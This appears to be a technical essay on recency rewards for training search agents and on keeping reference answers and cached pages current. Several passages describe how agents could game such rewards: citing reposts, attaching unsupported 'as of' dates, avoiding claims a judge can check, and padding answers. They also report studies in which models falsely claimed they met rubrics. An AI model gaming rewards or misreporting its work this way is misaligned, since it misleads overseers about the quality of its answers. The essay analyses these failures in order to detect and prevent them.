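An agent can exploit a recency reward without any help from publishers. Most of the evidence comes from training with other rewards, so three of these four shortcuts are inferences:

| Shortcut | Evidence | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the newest repost | Inferred; models have learned a similar shortcut from website names | Compare archived versions and score content time |
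| Add "as of" to everything | Inferred; a model has learned to claim that it met its rubric | Check that the source supports the date |
| Avoid claims that a judge can check | Observed in training, but with rewards for factual accuracy | Reward detail and relevance as well |
| Drop sound older work | Inferred | Include questions whose answer is in an old source |

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to choose the better of two products. In 80% of the training pairs, the better product came from the same invented shop. Afterwards, when the two products were equally good, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time. An agent could learn to pick the newest page in the same way. A recency term in the reward would strengthen this habit because it rewards a newer date even when the page reposts a claim that is wrong.

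An agent could satisfy a recency reward by adding a current date to an outdated claim. For example, it could write "As of December 2026, Corran Pumps employs 1,200 people" and cite the old article. A careless judge might take the date as a sign that the agent had checked. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar problem in which a model increasingly claimed during training that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they left out the explanation the task required. The team rescored those answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. A judge of recency could likewise be required to quote the passage that supports the date.

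An agent can also take a shortcut by dating old figures truthfully, because the combined reward gives full credit to an outdated figure with the right date. An agent that dated ten old claims correctly would score 1.0, while one that looked for current figures and got nine of the ten right would score 0.9. If this reward makes up 12% of the total, the agent with the old figures comes out 0.012 ahead. The rubric criterion suggested earlier, "gives the current headcount", can outweigh that advantage. If the rubric makes up half of the total and has seven equal criteria, missing one lowers the total by 0.071.

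An agent can satisfy a recency reward by avoiding claims that a judge can check. For example, "Corran Pumps is a medium-sized manufacturer" gives the judge little to look up. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of behaviour when they rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that were correct. Its answers became shorter and less detailed. In early experiments, the model also padded an answer with true but irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law.

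They changed the reward to

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

where T is the number of claims, F is the number that are correct, and B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and overall quality count. With λ = 0.1, and leaving out B, an answer with a single correct claim scores 0.57, while one with 45 correct claims out of 50 scores 1.27. If the reward were only the share of correct claims, the short answer would win by 1 to 0.9.

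With this reward, factual precision rose by 23.1 points on average and the answers contained 23% more correct facts. But Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, could not reproduce the gains with a tenth of the training. They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from their version. Rewarding detail can therefore encourage padding, so the judge should count only claims that help answer the question.

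A recency reward gives the agent a reason to replace a strong study from 2005 with a weak one from 2026. Without such a reward, models don't always favour new work. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that four of six models chose significantly older papers than human authors did, by 1.6 to 3.1 years on average, when citing research that contrasted with a paper's own claims. Web search may favour newer material. Prior and colleagues found that models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on legal questions about events since late 2014 than on questions about earlier events.

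### Hiding dates from the relevance score

A developer can remove the dates before a judge scores relevance and check timeliness separately. The false dates in the experiment by Fang and colleagues could then not affect the relevance scores. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), which found that file names slightly bias judges, recommends scrambling such labels before scoring. It also found that judges often gave lower scores to texts without an informative label, so the developer should hide the dates on every page.

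The text may still reveal its age, for example by naming a former prime minister. Some questions also specify a period, such as "in early 2023", and a judge can't tell whether a page fits without knowing what period the page describes. The judge may get another date from its own instructions. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined eleven widely used model-testing systems and found that none fixes this date by default, so developers should set and record it themselves.

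### Checking whether the page really changed

A judge can use archived copies of the page, as described earlier, to check whether the cited sentence is older than the page's new date. On-Page.ai's comparison ignores numbers, but this check should include them so that it detects a corrected headcount.

Archives had usable copies of only 72% of the articles in On-Page.ai's study. A page reposted at a new address has no earlier archived copy, and neither do the republished pages that Hu and colleagues created for their tests. For these pages, the judge would have to search other websites for the same sentence. An unchanged sentence may also still be true, because an editor can check a fact and find nothing to correct.

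Scoring the estimated content time handles reposts better. The directory's figure for Corran would be dated to the end of 2023, no matter how recently the directory copied it. But an agent could learn to prefer pages whose content time the estimator gets wrong. A reward for newer content would also still penalise a 2015 rule that remains in force. A pass-or-fail test against the expiry boundary, like Baidu's, avoids this penalty because content that passes gets no extra reward for being newer.

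### Questions whose answer is in an old source

For some training questions, the older of two sources should have the right answer. If the old page is right half the time, comparing dates is no better than guessing. In the shop experiment, when each shop had the better product equally often, the models chose between equally good products about evenly. But newer pages are often better evidence on the real web, and an agent trained on an even split may give their dates too little weight.

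Some of these cases come from questions about past events. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning on dated legal questions. In one set of tests, it made 502 searches that mentioned a time, compared with 97 to 227 for other agents built on the same model. It learned to do this from rewards for its results, with no reward for how it worded its searches.

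The judge needs similar tests. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used 48 internet standards that newer documents had replaced. They wrote four kinds of answer:

- one that cites the replaced document as current, which is wrong;
- one that cites the new document, which is right;
- one that cites the old document for a date before its replacement, which is right;
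- one that cites a different old document, which a newer one has amended but not replaced, which is also right.

A judge that rejects every old document would catch all the errors but also reject many correct answers. In a pilot, an open 32-billion-parameter model flagged almost every old citation, whatever date the question was about. GPT-5.5, given only the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, caught 46 of the 48 errors. It wrongly called the cited document outdated in 8 of the 48 answers about amended documents and in none of the 48 about earlier dates.

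Giving the judge a list of replacements helped when the list was complete but did harm when it had gaps. Of 24 replaced documents that the list wrongly gave as "in force", Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 1, compared with 23 without the list. Warning it that the list might be incomplete raised this to 22, but Gemini again called some amended documents outdated. An agent could learn to cite documents whose replacements are missing from the list, although nobody seems to have reported this in training.

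### Measuring the damage during training

A developer can detect these shortcuts by keeping some measures out of the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a medical model's reward rose while its answers got worse on criteria that the training didn't use. Two judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. For a recency reward, the developer could regularly look up a sample of claims and compare the share that still hold with the average recency score. If the score rises and the share doesn't, the agent has probably learned to choose dates.

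*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. Such a panel could detect an unsupported "as of", but it would need search tools to find that Corran had closed a factory. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the agent to rely on any one criterion. This wouldn't fix a recency criterion that measures the wrong date, because newer dates would still earn the agent reward whenever the criterion was in use.

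## Keeping reference answers, rubrics and stored pages up to date during training

Reference answers and rubric criteria can expire, as described earlier, and training can then discourage the agent from reporting the current fact.

Suppose that in 2024 a developer stored 1,200 as the reference answer for Corran Pumps' headcount, and in December 2026 used it to train an agent on the live web. Seven of eight attempts answer 1,200 and earn 1. The eighth finds out about the factory closure, answers 850 and earns 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the seven wrong answers each get a training signal of +0.38 and the right one gets −2.65. The rarer the right answer is, the more strongly training discourages it. If all eight attempts answer 850, they all earn 0 and the agent learns nothing from the question.

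Answers can also expire during training. If answers change once a year on average, the constant-rate formula predicts that 17% of them will expire during a 70-day run like DR Tulu's.

### How many stored answers have expired

Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers behind their models' apparent failures on fast-changing questions. Changing facts caused 86% of the annotation errors they found. In 76% the answer itself had changed, and in 10% the page that once supported the answer no longer did. (These are shares of the errors, not of the 144 questions.)

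Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured the problem in five popular tests of factual knowledge. In one of them, the stored answer for the world's most populous country was still China, although India had overtaken it. A model picked out the questions whose answers can change, and a search system looked up the current answers in July 2025. The last column below multiplies the two before it:

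| Test | Released | Answers that can change | Share of those that were outdated | Outdated share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The team then tested eight models on the questions whose answers can change. Depending on the model and the test, 8% to 24% of the answers were up to date but were marked wrong.

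These rates are probably too high. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so a rate of 64% would mean its stored answers are right less often than random guesses. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini lost credit for a current answer on 24.1% of the questions, when only 24.2% had changed. To do that, it would have had to know nearly every new answer, yet it got only about 17% of the unchanged questions right. More likely, the model that compared the answers was inconsistent, for example by treating a different wording as a different fact. The lookups were also wrong in about 10% of a sample of 105. The study is good evidence that stored answers in widely used tests go out of date, but weaker evidence of how many do.

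Stored passages can hide outdated reference answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Qwen 2.5 7B matched the current answers 2.7 percentage points more often than the stored ones without the passages, but 12.2 points less often with them. The old passages led the model to old answers, which matched the old answer key and so counted as correct.

### Frozen, live and replayed settings

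A developer can stop answers from expiring by freezing the pages and the answers on the same date. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) describes a free search service built on two frozen collections: English pages from ClueWeb22, which dates from 2022, and a snapshot of the web from late 2024. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) pairs hard research questions with a fixed collection that includes supporting documents verified by people and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't contain the answer. It has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, according to *CORE* (2026), a study of search agents that uses it. Both projects are for testing agents, but developers can freeze a training collection in the same way.

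The main benefit of a frozen collection is that runs are repeatable, because the same query can return the same pages next year. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, points out that controlled comparisons are difficult with a live search service because the system behind it changes.

The judge's instructions also need to include the date of the collection. Wang and colleagues, whose training method gives an agent more credit for its useful searches, used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Their instructions say that the knowledge base "was last updated in 2018" and forbid the judge to use outside knowledge. This stops the judge from marking down a search because of something that happened in 2020.

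A single snapshot of an encyclopedia gives the agent little practice in checking for newer versions. If the article on Corran lists 1,200 employees, the stored answer is also 1,200, and searching for a newer figure never raises the reward. Hard negatives don't solve this unless some of them are outdated versions of the right answer.

The remedy is to put old and new versions in the same collection. For Corran, a developer would include both the 2024 article and the 2025 news of the closure, and date the task after the closure. *DeepResearchGym* indexes its two collections separately, so an agent searching only one won't see how a page changed between 2022 and 2024. A developer could let the agent search both at once. The developer should also date some tasks before the change and hide the later pages, so that the newest page in the collection isn't always the right one.

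On the live web, the agent finds real corrections, reposts and outdated pages without special preparation. But the developer has to keep the reference answers current and pay for the searches, and can't repeat a run exactly.

As a compromise, the agent can search the web as it stood on a chosen date. Chai and colleagues built a system like this to test forecasters, by filtering live search results. Their filter also removes any page that gives away the answer. A research agent's job is to find that page, so a developer would have to change the filter before using it to train one. If an editor updated a 2024 article last week, the filter may block the page, but the developer would need an archived copy to recover the 2024 version.

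| Setting | What the agent can learn about checking dates | Cost | Can the developer repeat a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen collection | Little, unless it contains old and new versions | Low once built | Yes |
| Live web | Most, if the reference answers are current | Search fees, delays and constant upkeep | No |
| Replayed past | To treat a chosen date as today and compare the versions available then | Search fees plus a model to filter every result | Partly, because the live results underneath still change |

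A sensible plan is to train mostly on a frozen collection with several versions of each fact, then finish with a shorter period on the live web. Nobody seems to have tested this for temporal checks.

### Old copies in live search

Even a live search may return an old page, because search services store copies and reuse them. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested this between September and November 2026 on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. They used 90 home pages that change often:

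1. They asked each service about a page, which gave it a chance to store a copy.
2. Twenty minutes later they asked again, using the same address.
3. At the same time they asked about the page with a random tag added to its address, which makes the services fetch a fresh copy.
4. They compared both answers with their own download of the page.

An answer counted as stale if it didn't match the download but the answer from the fresh copy did. The team also counted the reverse, which old copies can't explain, to see how often answers differ for other reasons:

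| Service | Stale answers | Reverse cases | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 | 3 | 0.0005 |
| xAI | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
| Google | 17 | 13 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 9 | 1.0 |

Only Anthropic's service gave a clear result. It is also the only one that reports when it fetched a page, and 65% of its copies were more than an hour old, so the first question must often have been answered from an older copy too.

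A second test gave clearer results for the other services. The team asked them for numbers that only rise, such as the length of a blockchain, so each answer showed how old the service's copy of the page was. On most of these pages, Google's typical answer was almost current, OpenAI's was about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. A website can state how long others may reuse its pages, but these statements had no visible effect on the delays.

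An eleven-hour delay hardly matters for a headcount, but it matters for a share price or an election result. Such a delay matters more in training because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI share stored copies of pages between customers, so eight attempts at the same question may all read the same old page. If the judge uses the same service as the agent, it may also read that copy and confirm an outdated claim.

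To avoid stored copies, the judge should fetch important pages itself or add a random tag to their addresses. Anthropic's newest fetching tool also has a setting that turns off stored copies. A record of a fetch doesn't prove that the model read the new page. In tests on the researchers' own websites, OpenAI's system fetched the updated page but still gave the old answer to about 60% of follow-up questions.

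### Reusing a stored page within an error budget

Fetching every page again would use a lot of resources, and most pages don't need it. The caching system from Mansoor and colleagues sets an error budget, the highest acceptable risk that a stored item is out of date. The limit is 10% for finished answers, as described earlier, but 20% for lists of search results and 35% for page text, because the model still reads those before it answers.

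If h is the half-life of a class of question, the system estimates the risk after time t as

risk = 1 − 2^(−m · t/h)

where m is 1.5 for answers, 1.2 for lists of results and 1 for pages. Setting the risk equal to the budget ε gives the longest time the system can keep an item:

t = (h/m) · log₂(1/(1 − ε))

| Type of question | Reuse an answer for | Reuse a list of results for | Reuse a page for |
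|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing | 18 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Medium | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Slow-changing | 39 hours | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| "Timeless" | 2.2 days | 5.9 days | 14 days |

When a stored answer is too old, the system tries to reuse the stored list of search results and generates a new answer from the pages. If the list is also too old, it searches again. It never reuses anything for live information such as traffic. In a simulation with copies up to a day old, these rules avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of the reused items came from pages that had changed. Most of the queries were rewordings of one another, which made reuse easier, but a training run also repeats each question many times.

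For a page slightly over its limit, the system checks with the website whether the page has changed since the last fetch. In a live test, only 11% of servers confirmed that a page was unchanged, so a developer can't rely on this check.

The budget applies to each item, not to the whole report. If a report uses five stored pages, each at the 35% limit, and they change independently, there is a 12% chance that none has changed. For a temporal check, the developer should set a stricter limit and never reuse a stored verdict such as "current" after the claim itself expires.

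### Maintaining answers and rubrics

**Give every answer a validity period.** For Corran, the developer would store 1,200 until May 2025 and 850 from then on. The simple reward R = g(ŷ, y) then becomes

R = g(ŷ, y(r))

where y(r) is the stored answer that was true on the report's date, r. Someone can then rescore an old report without penalising it for later changes.

Hu and colleagues use a simpler version of this. For two of their three question sets, they tell the model to answer as of a given year and to use the end of that year if it needs an exact date. For one of these two sets, they also tell the judge not to replace the reference answers with newer facts. A year is too coarse for training, though. With "2025" instead of a full date, a correct headcount of 1,200 in a report from March 2025 would count as wrong.

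**Each factual criterion should have an expiry date.** If a fact changes once a year on average and the developer wants the criterion to be right with 95% probability, someone needs to check it every 19 days, or three times during a 70-day run. Until someone checks an expired criterion, the judge should skip it and average the others. A criterion such as "gives the current headcount" doesn't expire, but the judge has to look up the number or take it from the dated answers.

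**Developers can refresh some answers automatically.** PAT-Questions, a 2024 benchmark that Hu and colleagues cite, is a self-updating set of questions about the present. If a fact is in a structured database, developers can store the query with the answer and rerun it on a schedule. Other facts need a web search. Jiang and colleagues got only 22% of their current answers from Wikipedia.

A refresh can also introduce errors. The instructions that Jiang and colleagues gave their search system let it accept evidence that isn't the most recent, and rule out old evidence only if it is more than ten years out of date. Even a better system will make mistakes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 stored answers have changed since last month and each lookup is wrong 10% of the time. If the developer replaces every answer with the result of one lookup, about 100 answers will be wrong, compared with 30 if they had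 changed nothing. If they replace an answer only when two independent lookups agree on a new one, they will catch about 24 of the 30 changes and add at most 10 errors.

Developers can use the agent's own attempts to decide which stored answers to check first. If several attempts cite a newer source and agree on an answer that differs from the stored one, developers should stop using the question until someone has checked it.

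Developers should remove questions that nobody can keep current, including those whose answers change faster than the developer can check them and those whose only source has disappeared. If a page has changed but the answer is still right, a saved copy of the page may be enough to keep the question.

The developer can move some fast-changing questions to a frozen collection with a fixed date and both the old and new versions of each page. Removing all of these questions would leave the agent without practice on the facts that most need checking. For example, a question about today's share price can stay in the training set if it is changed to ask about 5 December 2026 and the collection also includes the prices from the days before.
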